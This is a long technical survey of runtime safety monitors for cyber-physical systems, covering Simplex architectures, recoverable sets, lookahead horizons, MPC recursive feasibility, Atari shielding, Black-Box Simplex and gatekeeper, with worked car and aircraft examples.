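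Many reachability tools avoid a fixed grid by tracking whole regions, but Yang and colleagues report that the number of regions still tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. The tools also enclose the true set of reachable states in simpler shapes, and the slack grows with time. Finding recoverable states means tracking the plant under S with no time limit, because nobody knows in advance how long S will need to overcome the plant's momentum. The slack can therefore grow until the computation no longer converges, even when the true set is bounded. If the computation does converge, the slack makes the result conservative, excluding some states that S could have handled. Yang and colleagues add that useful results often take considerable experience and trial and error with the tool's settings.

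Lyapunov functions can identify recoverable states without simulating the plant over time. A Lyapunov function V(x) (unrelated to the set V above) behaves like an energy that always falls while S acts, so the plant can never leave a region of the form V(x) ≤ c. If the region also contains no unsafe state, it is recoverable. For a linear plant with a linear backup, such a function can be found efficiently by solving linear matrix inequalities. It has the form V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is here a matrix, and the region is an ellipsoid. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), engineers have designed Simplex systems this way for tasks as complicated as automated F-16 landings.

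An ellipsoidal region can leave out many safe states. Suppose that S steers a car to a parking point 1 m short of the wall. Let e be the car's position relative to that point, positive towards the wall, and v its speed. S applies an acceleration of −e − v. Then V = 1.5e² + ev + v² falls at the rate e² + v², and the largest ellipse that stays clear of the wall is V ≤ 1.25. For a car at rest, this region reaches only 0.91 m back from the parking point. But S overshoots the point by only about 16% of the starting distance, so the car could start from rest as far as 6.1 m back without touching the wall. The ellipse is symmetric about the parking point, so the wall on one side also limits how far the ellipse extends on the other, where there is no danger. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) calls such regions "usually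 very conservative" and cites work that uses reachability analysis to enlarge them.

A barrier certificate gives the designer more freedom in choosing the shape of the recoverable set. It is a function h of the state that is negative on every unsafe state and cannot pass from non-negative to negative while S acts. The states with h ≥ 0 then form a recoverable set. For the car with half-force brakes, h = −x1 − x2² works while the car is moving towards the wall. S gives an acceleration of −1/2, so h changes at the rate −x2 + x2 = 0. A car that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps the same h until it stops, so it cannot reach the far side of the wall, where h is negative. The designer proves this by checking an inequality at each state, without simulation.

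Finding h is harder than checking it. Yang and colleagues search among polynomials with sum-of-squares optimization, which looks for coefficients that express each required inequality as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. Numerical errors sometimes make the software return wrong answers, so they check each certificate with Z3, an automated logic solver. Their two case studies are small, a water tank with one continuous variable and a car at a stop sign with two. The method also needs equations of motion that are polynomial or that the designer can rewrite as polynomials. Damare and colleagues therefore also implement an alternative that trains a neural network to serve as h, then uses an optimizer to look for states where the network violates the conditions. Any such states guide further training, and the network is accepted as part of the proof only once the optimizer finds none.

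Damare and colleagues also use the certificate while the system runs, to avoid computing reachable sets. Their monitor extrapolates h to the end of the next control period with a Taylor expansion and subtracts a bound on the error. It switches to S if the result is not positive, or if the state is close enough to its operating limits to cross them within the period. Their proof uses this final value as a lower bound on h for the whole period, which is not valid in general. If the plant crosses the tip of an unsafe region between two checks, h can fall below zero and be positive again by the end of the period, though with short periods the dip will usually be slight. Using the lowest extrapolated value over the period instead of the last one would fix this.

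Newer work combines these methods. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) first certify a small core region with a method related to the Lyapunov method, then use reachability analysis to add states from which the backup provably returns to the core. The heavy computation happens before the robot runs. On their wheeled robot, the monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. This robot is an easy case for the analysis, which tracks only two variables, the robot's sideways distance from its path and its heading error. Where such computation isn't feasible, a monitor can simulate the backup from the current state while the system runs.

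### Is the 2011 sandboxing method unsafe?

Miller and colleagues classify earlier methods by whether they guarantee safety over unlimited time. They say the method in *Sandboxing controllers for cyber-physical systems* (Bak, Manamcheri and colleagues, 2011) does not. That method surrounds an unverified controller with a verified wrapper that can take control of the plant. The classification is surprising, partly because Sayan Mitra co-wrote both papers. Miller and colleagues group the method with rules that compute the states reachable from the current one and switch if any of them is unsafe.

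The three-state plant would be a counterexample if that description were right, but Bak and colleagues describe their 2011 method as using both reachability and time-bounded reachability. A rule that only looked a short way ahead under U would need only time-bounded reachability. A designer needs reachability without a time limit to find the states from which S eventually fails, and can then use the time-bounded kind to determine whether U could reach one of those states before S takes over. Together they would give the control-period rule, which is safe. Miller and colleagues themselves point out that a reachability rule becomes safe if it switches at the edge of the recoverable set, which designers typically compute by backward reachability from the unsafe states.

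In *Hybrid Cyberphysical System Verification with Simplex Using Discrete Abstractions*, Bak, Greer and Mitra (2010), two of whom also co-wrote the 2011 paper, derive switching logic that guarantees safety. They replace the continuous plant with a finite model and obtain the logic by model checking, an exhaustive search of the model's behaviour. They used this method with the manufacturer John Deere to build the monitor for an off-road vehicle, and report formally verifying that the monitor was correct and timely.

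The "unsafe" label is therefore probably a mistake. It would be correct for a version that followed S for only a fixed time, because that version would accept states from which S fails later. Miller and colleagues don't make that objection, and their counterexample applies only to rules that accept every state outside B.

The classification is also inconsistent about *SOTER*. Miller and colleagues call Mehmood and colleagues' method safe only with a qualification, because its guarantee requires the safe states to form a recoverable set for S. SOTER's theorem has the same requirement, but they call SOTER safe without qualification.

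## Can a long enough horizon close the gap?

For some plants, simulating U for longer is enough to make the popular rule safe. This only takes more processor time, whereas computing a recoverable set is hard for a plant with many variables. The required horizon depends on how long U can keep the plant out of B after S can no longer save it.

### A sufficient condition

Suppose the monitor predicts U exactly for N steps and lets U act only if none of the N predicted states is in B. Let R be the largest recoverable set. The result below follows from Miller and colleagues' definitions but is not one of their theorems.

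The N-step rule is safe if the plant starts in R and if, for every state q in R from which U would take the plant out of R, leaving U in control from q would bring the plant into B within N steps.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the plant is in a state q of R. If S acts, the next state is in R because R is forward invariant under S. If U acts, the monitor has found no state of B among the next N states under U. By the condition, U therefore does not lead out of R from q, so the next state is in R again. The plant never leaves R, and R contains no state of B. ∎

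In the three-state plant with the lengthened path, where n doomed states lie between q0 and qB, N = n + 1 is enough.

A designer who has computed R can use it as the accepted set and doesn't need a long horizon. The condition is useful when R is unknown but physics limits how long the plant can stay outside R without a violation.

If some state q in R fails the condition, a plant that starts in q leaves R on its first step. From there, S alone would eventually take the plant into B, so the plant's safety depends on U. This happens in Miller and colleagues' second example, where U moves the plant back and forth between q0 and q1 forever. No N meets the condition there, and a perfect simulation of any length shows no violation.

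If U stays outside R for a long time, it can also cause a crash that the monitor predicts correctly. Suppose a car starts from rest and drives laps of a circular track with a radius of 200 m, and a wall stands 5 m outside its path. S brakes at 8 m/s² in a straight line. The wall is always √(205² − 200²) = 45 m straight ahead, but S needs 56.25 m to stop from 30 m/s. The car therefore leaves R when its speed passes about 27 m/s and stays outside for as long as it drives at 30 m/s.

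After ten laps, or about seven minutes, U misses the bend. A monitor with a one-minute horizon predicts this a minute ahead and switches to S, which brakes in a straight line and hits the wall at about 13 m/s. To prevent the crash, the monitor would have had to predict the missed bend before the first lap at full speed.

### The horizon a car needs

On a straight road towards a wall, a coasting car cannot stay outside R for long. Let v be its speed, b the braking rate of S, and δ the total delay between the moment the simulated path first touches the wall and the moment S begins to brake. The monitor's simulation reaches vT metres ahead, where T is the horizon. The car covers vδ metres during the delay and needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The rule is therefore safe if

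T ≥ δ + v/(2b).

For a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 8 m/s², the horizon must be at least 1.875 seconds with no delay, compared with one second in the earlier example where the car hit the wall. With a half-second delay, it must be at least 2.375 seconds.

The required horizon changes if U accelerates or brakes. Ignore the delay, and suppose U holds a constant acceleration a. At the edge of R, the car is v²/(2b) from the wall. The simulation reaches the wall from there if

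vT + aT²/2 ≥ v²/(2b).

Solving for v gives the speeds that a horizon T covers:

v ≤ bT(1 + √(1 + a/b)).

The formula also holds for a U that brakes less hard than S, with a between −b and 0. For b = 8 m/s², it gives these values:

| What U does | Horizon needed at 30 m/s | Top speed covered by a 1 s horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates at 3 m/s² | 1.73 s | 17.4 m/s |
| Coasts | 1.875 s | 16 m/s |
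| Brakes at 7 m/s² | 2.77 s | 10.8 m/s |
| Brakes at just under 8 m/s² | just under 3.75 s | just over 8 m/s |

The horizon must be longer for a controller that brakes slightly too weakly than for one that doesn't brake at all, because weak braking delays the impact without preventing it. Suppose the designer chose 1.875 seconds on the assumption that U coasts, but U starts braking at 7 m/s² when the car is 60 m from the wall at 30 m/s. The simulation first predicts a collision 1.3 seconds later, when the car is 26.8 m away at 20.9 m/s. S then takes over but needs 27.2 m to stop, so the car hits the wall at about 2.5 m/s.

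The last row of the table approaches v/b, the time S needs to stop the car. If U cannot brake harder than S and cannot steer, a horizon of v/b is enough whatever U does. Full braking delays a collision longer than any other permitted input, and even with full braking, a car outside R hits the wall within v/b seconds.

Without a speed limit, no fixed horizon is long enough. If a car accelerates from rest at 3 m/s², a one-second horizon fails when the car starts more than about 69 m from the wall, because it is then going faster than 17.4 m/s when it leaves R. A five-second horizon also fails if the car starts more than about 1.7 km away. With a speed limit of 40 m/s, five seconds covers every U on this road, not accounting for any delay.

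A horizon chosen for the top speed makes the monitor overcautious at lower speeds. With a five-second horizon, the monitor stops a car coasting at 10 m/s when it is 50 m from the wall, although S needs only 6.25 m to stop it. With an infinite horizon, the monitor would stop a coasting car at any distance. A designer can reduce this overcaution by setting the horizon to the stopping time at the current speed, plus an allowance for delay.

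### Plants that fail slowly

A designer would like a horizon that works for every U, and an assumption from reinforcement learning research provides one. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it lies outside the viability kernel but is not yet a violation. They assume that there is some number H* such that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H* steps, whatever the agent does. In their example, a car is approaching a pedestrian, and the time it needs to stop completely limits how far ahead the agent must plan.

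If S is good enough that R is the whole viability kernel, this assumption makes N = H* + 1 sufficient for every U that the monitor predicts exactly. When U leads out of R, the next state is either in B or irrecoverable, so U enters B within H* + 1 steps. If S is weaker than the best permitted input, as on the circular track, some states outside R are viable, and U can stay in them indefinitely.

Thomas and colleagues use the assumption to train an agent instead of a monitor. Their algorithm gives the agent a penalty C at every step after a violation, and they prove that the best policy avoids irrecoverable states if C is large enough. If rewards range from 0 to 1, C must exceed γ^(−H*) − 1, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, this is about 0.11 when H* is 10, 1.7 when it is 100, and more than 23,000 when it is 1,000. In their experiments with simulated robots, they did not know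 H*. They tried simulations of 5 and 10 steps and used 10 because it worked slightly better. They avoided much longer simulations because prediction errors compound with each step.

*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses a similar property and states that it should hold for systems whose actuators have reasonably good control over the motion. But it can fail even for a very simple plant. Suppose the state x becomes 2x + u at each step, u can be any number from −1 to 1, and B contains every x with |x| > 10. At x = 1, the input −1 holds the plant in place forever. At x = 1 + ε, even the best input lets the excess ε double at every step, so a violation is inevitable. It takes 14 steps if ε is 0.001 and 24 steps if ε is 0.000001. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no H* exists. A pole tipped very slightly beyond the angle its motor can correct behaves similarly, because it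 falls slowly at first.

### Moving obstacles

Roboticists studied this problem as inevitable collision states, a concept Fraichard and Asama introduced in *Inevitable collision states*. They applied it to a robot with limited sensing that moves among obstacles it may not know about. The planner accepts only motions that always leave the robot able to avoid an unexpected obstacle. A state that is not an inevitable collision state is viable in the terms used here, meaning that at least one collision-free path of unlimited length starts from it.

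Fraichard's *A Short Paper About Motion Safety* gives three criteria for safe motion. A robot must consider its own dynamics, the future behaviour of other objects, and an infinite time horizon. The paper allows an exception to the third in a static environment, where a horizon equal to the robot's stopping time is safe. This agrees with the v/b result for the car.

Moving objects can lengthen the required horizon. Suppose a truck approaches the car at a constant speed w and never brakes. The car must stop and then reverse until it moves away as fast as the truck approaches. If it brakes and accelerates in reverse at the same rate b, it needs a gap of (v + w)²/(2b) to avoid a collision. For v = 30 m/s, w = 10 m/s and b = 8 m/s², that is 100 m. With a slightly smaller gap, the car collides after almost (v + w)/b = 5 seconds of the best possible manoeuvre, compared with 3.75 seconds for a wall.

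If the car cannot reverse as fast as the truck approaches, the collision can be arbitrarily far in the future. Suppose the car is reversing at its top speed of 10 m/s on a narrow road, and the truck is 100 m away and moving at 10.1 m/s. The collision is inevitable but 1,000 seconds away, so even a ten-minute simulation would miss it. Fraichard rejects finite horizons in general for this reason.

The robots that Fraichard examined all violated the criteria. The museum guides Minerva, Rhino and Robox accepted a velocity only if the robot could stop before hitting an object, but their method treated moving people as stationary. The automated wheelchair MAid accounted for moving objects but in practice accepted velocities that led to a collision beyond a chosen horizon. Fraichard conjectures that these robots had worked in crowds without noticeable collision problems only because people kept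 out of their way, which would make the crowds an unacknowledged backup controller. Even his own group's planner for a car-like vehicle used a finite horizon for efficiency, though the group later built a checker for inevitable collision states without that limit.

### Recursive feasibility in model predictive control

Control engineers met the same problem in model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an MPC controller plans the next N inputs to minimise an objective function while keeping the predicted path within all constraints. It applies only the first input, then measures the new state and plans again. With a one-second horizon, it could choose a plan that meets every constraint but ends at 30 m/s one metre from a wall. At some later step, no plan would meet the constraints. MPC is recursively feasible if, whenever a plan that meets the constraints exists at one step, one also exists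 at the next.

The standard remedy is a terminal constraint, which the tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) explains for linear plants. The constraint requires every plan to end in a control invariant set, a set that the plant can always stay in under some permitted input. After the controller applies a plan's first input, the remaining inputs still lead into this set, and adding one more that keeps the plant there gives a valid plan for the next step. The tutorial recommends a large terminal set because a small one leaves fewer starting states from which a plan exists.

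The horizon must then be long enough to reach the terminal set. When the planned escape is to brake, *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) requires the horizon to exceed the stopping time under maximum braking. For the car at 30 m/s, this is 3.75 seconds, twice the horizon that sufficed for a coasting U, because the plan must contain the whole stop. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves more generally that, for plants with disturbances, a minimum sufficient horizon exists if the predicted path must end in a robustly invariant set. The proof assumes that the safety margin is a smooth function and that the states and reference commands range over closed and bounded sets.

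Other work drops the terminal constraint and relies on a long horizon. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann (2014) estimate the required length from how the optimal cost behaves at the boundary of the viability kernel. For linear plants with convex constraints and quadratic costs, *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC* shows that a long enough horizon works on any closed and bounded region strictly inside the kernel. The required horizon may grow as the region extends towards the boundary, so the result doesn't give one horizon for the whole kernel. *Recursive feasibility of continuous-time model predictive control without stabilising constraints* (2020) derives explicit formulas for the horizon from a bound on the cost of steering the plant to its target.

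Some of these bounds are too large to be practical. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, report that one earlier method avoids a demanding assumption but yields "typically very large horizon bounds". Their own method adds M steps to the end of an N-step plan and multiplies the cost of these extra steps by a weight λ.

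The proof uses a small region Ω around the target, where the cost of an M-step plan is at most β and the controller reliably makes progress. Every step outside Ω costs at least d. Perez and colleagues show that if the best plan isn't in Ω after N steps, it was never in Ω earlier, so it costs more than Nd + λβ. If the best plan from a state costs at most Nd + λβ, it must therefore reach Ω, even though no constraint requires it to. The controller is recursively feasible from all such states. Increasing λ enlarges this set until it includes any given state from which the controller can reach Ω in N steps.

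These bounds do not apply to a monitor that simulates U. An MPC controller chooses its path and can continue along it at the next step. Its cost function also steers it towards a region known to be safe. The monitor cannot influence the path U would take, and when it switches to S, the plant leaves the path the monitor just checked.

MPC is also often used without either kind of proof. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) notes that practitioners frequently omit the terminal constraint when a suitable set is hard to compute during operation, because the controller still works very well in practice.

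### Bounded lookahead in Atari games

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* tests finite horizons with a shield that predicts almost perfectly because it runs the game's own emulator. The shield searches for a safe path of H steps using every possible action, not only those the agent would choose. The argument used for Thomas and colleagues' assumption also shows that H = H* + 1 is enough if the game starts in a viable state.

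Giacobbe and colleagues, who built the shield, wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, such as not losing a life or not letting a gun overheat. They ran seven trained agents from 30 starting states per game. Every agent violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties held for all agents. Some properties are "shallow", meaning that a safe strategy still existed at most 10 frames before any violation. This is a horizon condition like the one above, but measured in frames.

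With H = 5, the shield made both agents it was tested on, DQN and IQN, satisfy all the shallow properties without further training. But 26 of the 43 properties for DQN and 21 for IQN failed in every run, both with and without the shield. In the bowling game, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after a bad throw, so a five-step shield finds nothing wrong with the throw. By the time it detects the miss, no action can change the result.

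Extending the horizon that far is infeasible with this method. The console has 18 possible actions, so the shield may have to examine about 1.9 million (18⁵) paths for H = 5 and about 3.6 trillion (18¹⁰) for H = 10. The shield usually avoids most of this work by trying the agent's preferred actions first and exploring others only after finding a violation, but this shortcut helps least when nearly every path is unsafe.

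*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) extends the lookahead without lengthening the simulations. It replaces the emulator with a learned model of the game and uses safety critics, networks trained to estimate future violations, to account for what happens after the simulated path ends. This removes the fixed cut-off, but the monitor then depends on the accuracy of two learned components, and the paper's bounds on detecting violations are probabilistic.

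## Does it help to simulate the backup controller instead?

Simulating U for longer makes the monitor rely on a long forecast of an unverified controller, and on the circular track even a correct forecast came too late for S. A monitor can avoid both problems by simulating S instead. It then checks whether S could still save the plant after one more step of U, rather than whether U is safe for a while. This check needs only U's current command and a forecast of S, which is usually the simpler controller and the one engineers have studied.

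### The simulation-based filter

Hobbs and colleagues turn this question into an algorithm. The designer first chooses a backup set, a small set of safe states that is forward invariant under S. For the car, it can contain all states in which the car stands still in front of the wall. At every step, the monitor does the following:

1. It computes the state that the plant would reach if U's command acted for one step.
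2. From that state, it simulates S for N steps.
3. It lets U act if the simulated path avoids B and ends in the backup set. Otherwise S acts.

Suppose the car coasts towards the wall at 30 m/s, S brakes at 8 m/s², and a step lasts 0.1 seconds. When the car is 60 m from the wall, the trial step takes the simulated car to 57 m, and S stops it after another 56.25 m, which is 0.75 m short of the wall, so the monitor accepts U. At the next check, the real car is at 57 m, and another step of coasting would leave 54 m. That is less than the 56.25 m S needs, so the monitor rejects U. S then brakes the real car from 57 m and stops it where the previous simulation predicted.

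Each simulation covers only a few seconds, but the guarantee has no time limit, for much the same reason that a terminal constraint makes MPC recursively feasible. Let R_N be the set of safe states from which N steps of S avoid B and end in the backup set. If S acts for one step from a state in R_N, the rest of the simulated path still avoids B, and one further step of S stays in the backup set. The next state is therefore in R_N as well, so R_N is recoverable. ∎

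The filter accepts U exactly when D(q, U) lies in R_N. It is therefore lookahead on a recoverable set, and Miller and colleagues' Proposition 1 makes it safe if the plant starts in R_N. Unlike the offline methods, it doesn't require anyone to compute the set. The monitor only tests whether one state belongs to it, so it can handle plants with hundreds of variables, for which even a coarse grid would be too large to compute. If an obstacle appears, the monitor updates its map and simulates again, whereas an engineer using an offline method would have to recompute the set.

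### What happens without the end condition

If the monitor doesn't require the path to end in the backup set, and accepts U whenever S avoids B for the length of the simulation, it can again accept U when S would enter B after the simulation ends. Suppose the car is 40 m from the wall at 30 m/s and the monitor simulates S for one second. The simulated car covers 26 m and is still 14 m from the wall, so the monitor finds no collision and accepts. But the car is still moving at 22 m/s, and S needs 56.25 m in total to stop it, more than the 40 m available.

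If the steps are very short, this monitor keeps accepting until 26 m remain. S then hits the wall at √(30² − 2 × 8 × 26) = 22 m/s. The impact was slightly slower, at 20.5 m/s, with the monitor that simulated U for one second. A braking car covers less road in a second than a coasting one, so simulating S predicts the collision later.

With the end condition, a horizon that is too short makes the car slow but not unsafe. The one-second check now rejects the car at 40 m, because the car is still moving at 22 m/s when the simulation ends. It rejects every speed above 8 m/s, however far away the wall is, because S can't stop the car from a higher speed in one second. If the designer drops the end condition, a horizon that is too short compromises safety instead.

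The same is true of Miller and colleagues' plant with the lengthened path. If n doomed states lead from q0 to qB, a simulation of S shorter than this path shows no problem with q1. But if the backup set is {q0}, the monitor rejects q1 at any horizon, because S never leads from q1 back to q0.

### Choosing a backup set

Small invariant sets are much easier to find than large ones, and engineers can often identify one from experience. For example, a ground vehicle or a drone that can hover can come to rest, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear air instead.

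In one example from Hobbs and colleagues, a spacecraft must keep a minimum distance from another without running out of fuel. With its engines off and the right velocity, it follows an ellipse around the other craft that is twice as long as it is wide. The states on all such ellipses whose half-width is at least the minimum distance form a backup set. Staying on the ellipse needs no thrust, so the spacecraft also meets the fuel requirement.

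Many of these sets have no thickness, so a car creeping at a centimetre per second or an aircraft a metre off its circle is outside the set. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a backup controller that pulls the plant back towards the set, or a larger invariant region around it.

A larger backup set also shortens the simulation. For a car at rest, for example, the Lyapunov ellipse around the parking point reached only 0.91 m back. But if the monitor uses that ellipse as its backup set and simulates S for four seconds, it accepts a car at rest 6 m back. The designer can thus verify some states offline and leave the rest to the simulation. However, errors in the model or the starting state can grow more in a longer simulation.

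The simulation also checks only a finite number of points along the path, so the plant could cross a thin unsafe region between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider the approximation good enough for most purposes and suggest finer steps or a smaller accepted region where it is not. If a car never exceeds 40 m/s and the points are 0.05 seconds apart, every part of the path is within 1 m of a checked point. Keeping every checked point more than 1 m from all obstacles then ensures that the path between the points is also clear.

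### Black-Box Simplex stores the plan

When the filter rejects U, S has to do in reality what it did in the simulation. A controller that only brakes will do this, but S may be a neural network or an optimization program that sometimes runs out of time or returns a bad answer. The monitor in Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex architecture stores the commands from the simulation, so it doesn't rely on S to produce them again.

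At each step, U proposes one command, and S extends it into a sequence starting with it. The decision module, which combines the monitor and the switch, checks the sequence. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored one; otherwise the module keeps the old sequence. The module then sends the first stored command to the plant and deletes it. Once only one command is left, the module repeats it forever.

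A sequence is permanently safe from a given state if the plant never enters B while the module executes the sequence in this way, under any disturbances the model allows. A decision module is correct if it accepts only permanently safe sequences. By Mehmood and colleagues' safety theorem, a correct decision module that starts with a permanently safe sequence keeps the plant out of B, whatever U and S propose.

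The proof is by induction. Suppose that the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state. If the module replaces it, the new sequence is permanently safe too, because the module is correct. The plant then executes the first command. By definition, the remaining commands are permanently safe from the state that follows, so the assumption holds again at the next step. ∎

Suppose the car at 60 m has stored the plan "coast for 0.1 seconds, brake to a stop, stay there". At 57 m, a fault makes S propose full acceleration. The module simulates the proposal, rejects it and brakes according to the stored plan. With the simulation-based filter, the car would hit the wall after the same fault, because that filter gives S control as soon as the check fails.

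The theorem does not require the safe states to form a recoverable set for S, a qualification that Miller and colleagues attach to this method. S may be wrong in every state, since it only makes proposals. The forward invariant set consists of pairs of a plant state and a stored sequence that is permanently safe from that state. Executing the stored sequence always leads to another such pair. The qualification is therefore correct if "the backup" means the stored plan but too strict if it means the controller S. The guarantee depends on having a safe plan at the start and a correct decision module.

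A module that rejects every proposal is also correct, but it would leave the machine on its first plan forever. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, on transparency. They call a command recoverable if it leads to a state from which a permanently safe sequence exists. U's commands always reach the plant if U issues only recoverable commands, S finds a permanently safe sequence beginning with U's command whenever one exists, and the module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

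For a plant with disturbances, the theorem requires "recoverable" to mean that a single sequence works for every disturbance during the first step. S must commit to a sequence before the disturbance occurs, so if different disturbances required different safe sequences, S might have nothing acceptable to propose.

### Robots and F-16s

Mehmood and colleagues first tested the architecture on simulated robots that cross to the opposite side of a circle. Both controllers were optimization programs, which the researchers made unreliable by stopping the optimization early. In a run with seven robots, S proposed a plan at step 11 in which two paths crossed. The module rejected it, and the robots safely followed the stored plan instead. In a run with twelve robots, the module fell back on a stored plan ten times. All twelve reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required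 minimum of 1.7.

The larger test used simulated F-16s that start on a circle and fly towards its centre at 807 feet per second. U steers each aircraft straight for the other side. S uses neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks handle only one intruder at a time, so each aircraft runs them against all the others. They also treat turns as starting at once, although an F-16 has to roll first. The initial stored plan has every aircraft flying clockwise circles.

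The table compares the smallest distance between any two aircraft when the networks act directly and when the decision module checks their plans. The module's limit was 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision.

| Aircraft | Circle diameter | Networks alone | With Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
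| 15 | 90,000 ft | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone kept a larger distance, but only by making every aircraft take a long detour. The decision module intervened later and less. The margin with fifteen aircraft was half a foot for the same reason, because the module lets U continue as long as the plan stays above the limit. That margin leaves no room for error, so on real aircraft the limit would have to include a buffer.

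On a laptop, the simulation of a single aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time. The module makes a decision every two seconds. In that time, it could simulate fifteen aircraft one after another only about 7 seconds ahead, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A real system would therefore probably need faster or parallel code. Late checks don't endanger the aircraft, but U can't regain control until a check finishes in time.

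### Do growing distances prove that a plan is safe?

A correct decision module has to establish safety for all time from a finite simulation, so it needs an end condition. For the aircraft, which have no fixed backup set, the module accepts a plan if, during the last several seconds of the simulation, every aircraft keeps its roll angle below 15 degrees and the distance between every pair grows. Mehmood and colleagues argue that the distances would keep growing if all aircraft then flew straight and level.

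For straight flight at constant speed, this is a proof. Let p be the position of one aircraft relative to another and w its relative velocity. After a time t, the square of their distance is

|p|² + 2t(p·w) + t²|w|².

If the distance is not shrinking now, p·w is at least zero and the expression can never decrease, so checking a single instant is enough and the several seconds are unnecessary.

But an aircraft rolled 10 degrees at 807 feet per second turns by about 0.4 degrees per second. Suppose two aircraft fly side by side, 2,000 feet apart, on courses that diverge by 0.3 degrees, and one of them is rolled 10 degrees towards the other. The distance between them has been growing for several seconds, so they pass the test. If levelling the wings takes two seconds, the rolled aircraft turns another 0.4 degrees towards the other. The courses then converge by 0.1 degrees, and about six minutes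 later the aircraft are less than 1,500 feet apart.

The test is therefore a heuristic, though it is close to a proof. In practice, a newer plan would almost certainly replace this one within six minutes, but the theorem must also hold if none does. Simulating until all wings are level, and only then checking p·w, would remove this counterexample.

The end test for the robots has a similar gap. It requires that their straight drift paths do not cross. That keeps the robots from occupying the same point, but Mehmood and colleagues count any distance below 1.7 units as a collision. Suppose one robot drifts at speed 1.5 and another is 3 units ahead, drifting in the same direction at speed 0.5 on a parallel path 1 unit to the side. The paths never cross, yet after 3 seconds the robots are side by side, only 1 unit apart. Such a case is unlikely in the experiment because S steers the robots outwards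 from the centre. The test could rule it out by using p and w to compute the smallest future distance between the robots.

### gatekeeper and committed trajectories

A monitor that checks only whether S could safely take over after the next step can reject U even when a later handover would be safe. In the earlier example of a truck blocking the car's lane, only U can steer. When the car is 40 m from the truck and moving at 30 m/s, the monitor finds that S would hit the truck, so it rejects U. Under U, the car would have been in the next lane two seconds later, 20 m past the truck, with clear road in which to stop.

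*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes a method that searches for such later handovers. At each update, gatekeeper chooses a handover time and builds a candidate trajectory. The candidate follows the planner's trajectory (the planner is U here) until the handover, then a backup trajectory that must reach the backup set within a fixed time. It is valid if it avoids B until it reaches the backup set. Since that set is forward invariant, a valid candidate is safe forever. gatekeeper commits to the best valid candidate, usually the one with the latest handover, and keeps its previous commitment if no candidate is valid.

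The search has only one variable, the handover time, so it takes less computation than optimizing a whole trajectory. It also gives a bound on how much performance the plan loses. Agrawal and Panagou evaluate a plan by how far it deviates from what U would do. This deviation is zero before the handover and can never be negative, so a better plan could reduce the total by at most the deviation after the handover.

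*Backup-Based Safety Filters*, a review from the same research group, shows that model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper. Shielding uses essentially the same test as the simulation-based filter. It checks only one handover time, the next update, while gatekeeper checks that time and many later ones. Gatekeeper therefore lets U act in every state where shielding does.

The review also measures the difference in simulation. A robot has to pass through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly travels along it at twice the robot's top speed. The only refuge is a pocket in the side wall. With shielding, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket until the obstacle had passed once, then left and reached the goal. U was in control for 87.5% of the steps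 with gatekeeper, compared with 55.3% with shielding. The advantage disappears if gatekeeper searches too short a period or tries too few handover times.

In the truck example, the later handover is safe only if the car follows U's predicted path for two seconds. Suppose the program running U freezes at 35 m. If the car has stored the path and a trusted tracking controller follows it, the car still steers around the truck. But if the car needs a new command from U at every step, nothing steers it, and S can't stop in time. Agrawal and Panagou's version commits to a stored trajectory. The review's version calls U for new commands while the last check remains valid, so it is safe only if U behaves as the simulation predicted. The one-step check avoids this problem because it uses only the command that U has already issued.

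### Extensions of gatekeeper

Researchers extended gatekeeper to harder settings in 2025, mainly by finding new kinds of backup set. Agrawal and Panagou applied it to aircraft flying in formation around 24 no-fly zones. The backup set was the leader's path, which a planner had computed in advance, so a follower in trouble could always join the leader. Of the three methods compared, only gatekeeper had no violations. It needed 3.6 seconds of computing for the whole flight, compared with 303 seconds for repeated trajectory optimization. However, because the aircraft can't stop, the backup set is invariant only until the leader's path ends, and the safety guarantee ends there too. Adding a holding circle at the end of the path would fix this.

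*Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) considers a drone without satellite navigation. Its position error grows by 3 cm for every metre it flies and returns to zero when the drone sees a known landmark. The backup sets are circular orbits around landmarks. With a permitted error of 9 m, the drone can fly 300 m between landmarks, and in simulation it reached its goal after several trips back. With 5 m, it could not reach the goal and flew out and back indefinitely without exceeding the limit, which is how a safe system should behave when its mission is impossible.

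*Provably Safe Stein Variational Clarity-Aware Informative Planning* (Naveed, Sahai and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that gathers measurements in an area where information loses value as it ages. Its planner proposes several trajectories at once, and gatekeeper tries several handover times on each. The robot executes the best-scoring candidate that passes the safety check, so one unsafe proposal doesn't force it to fall back on S. The backup set may also change over time, provided S can keep the robot inside it as it changes.

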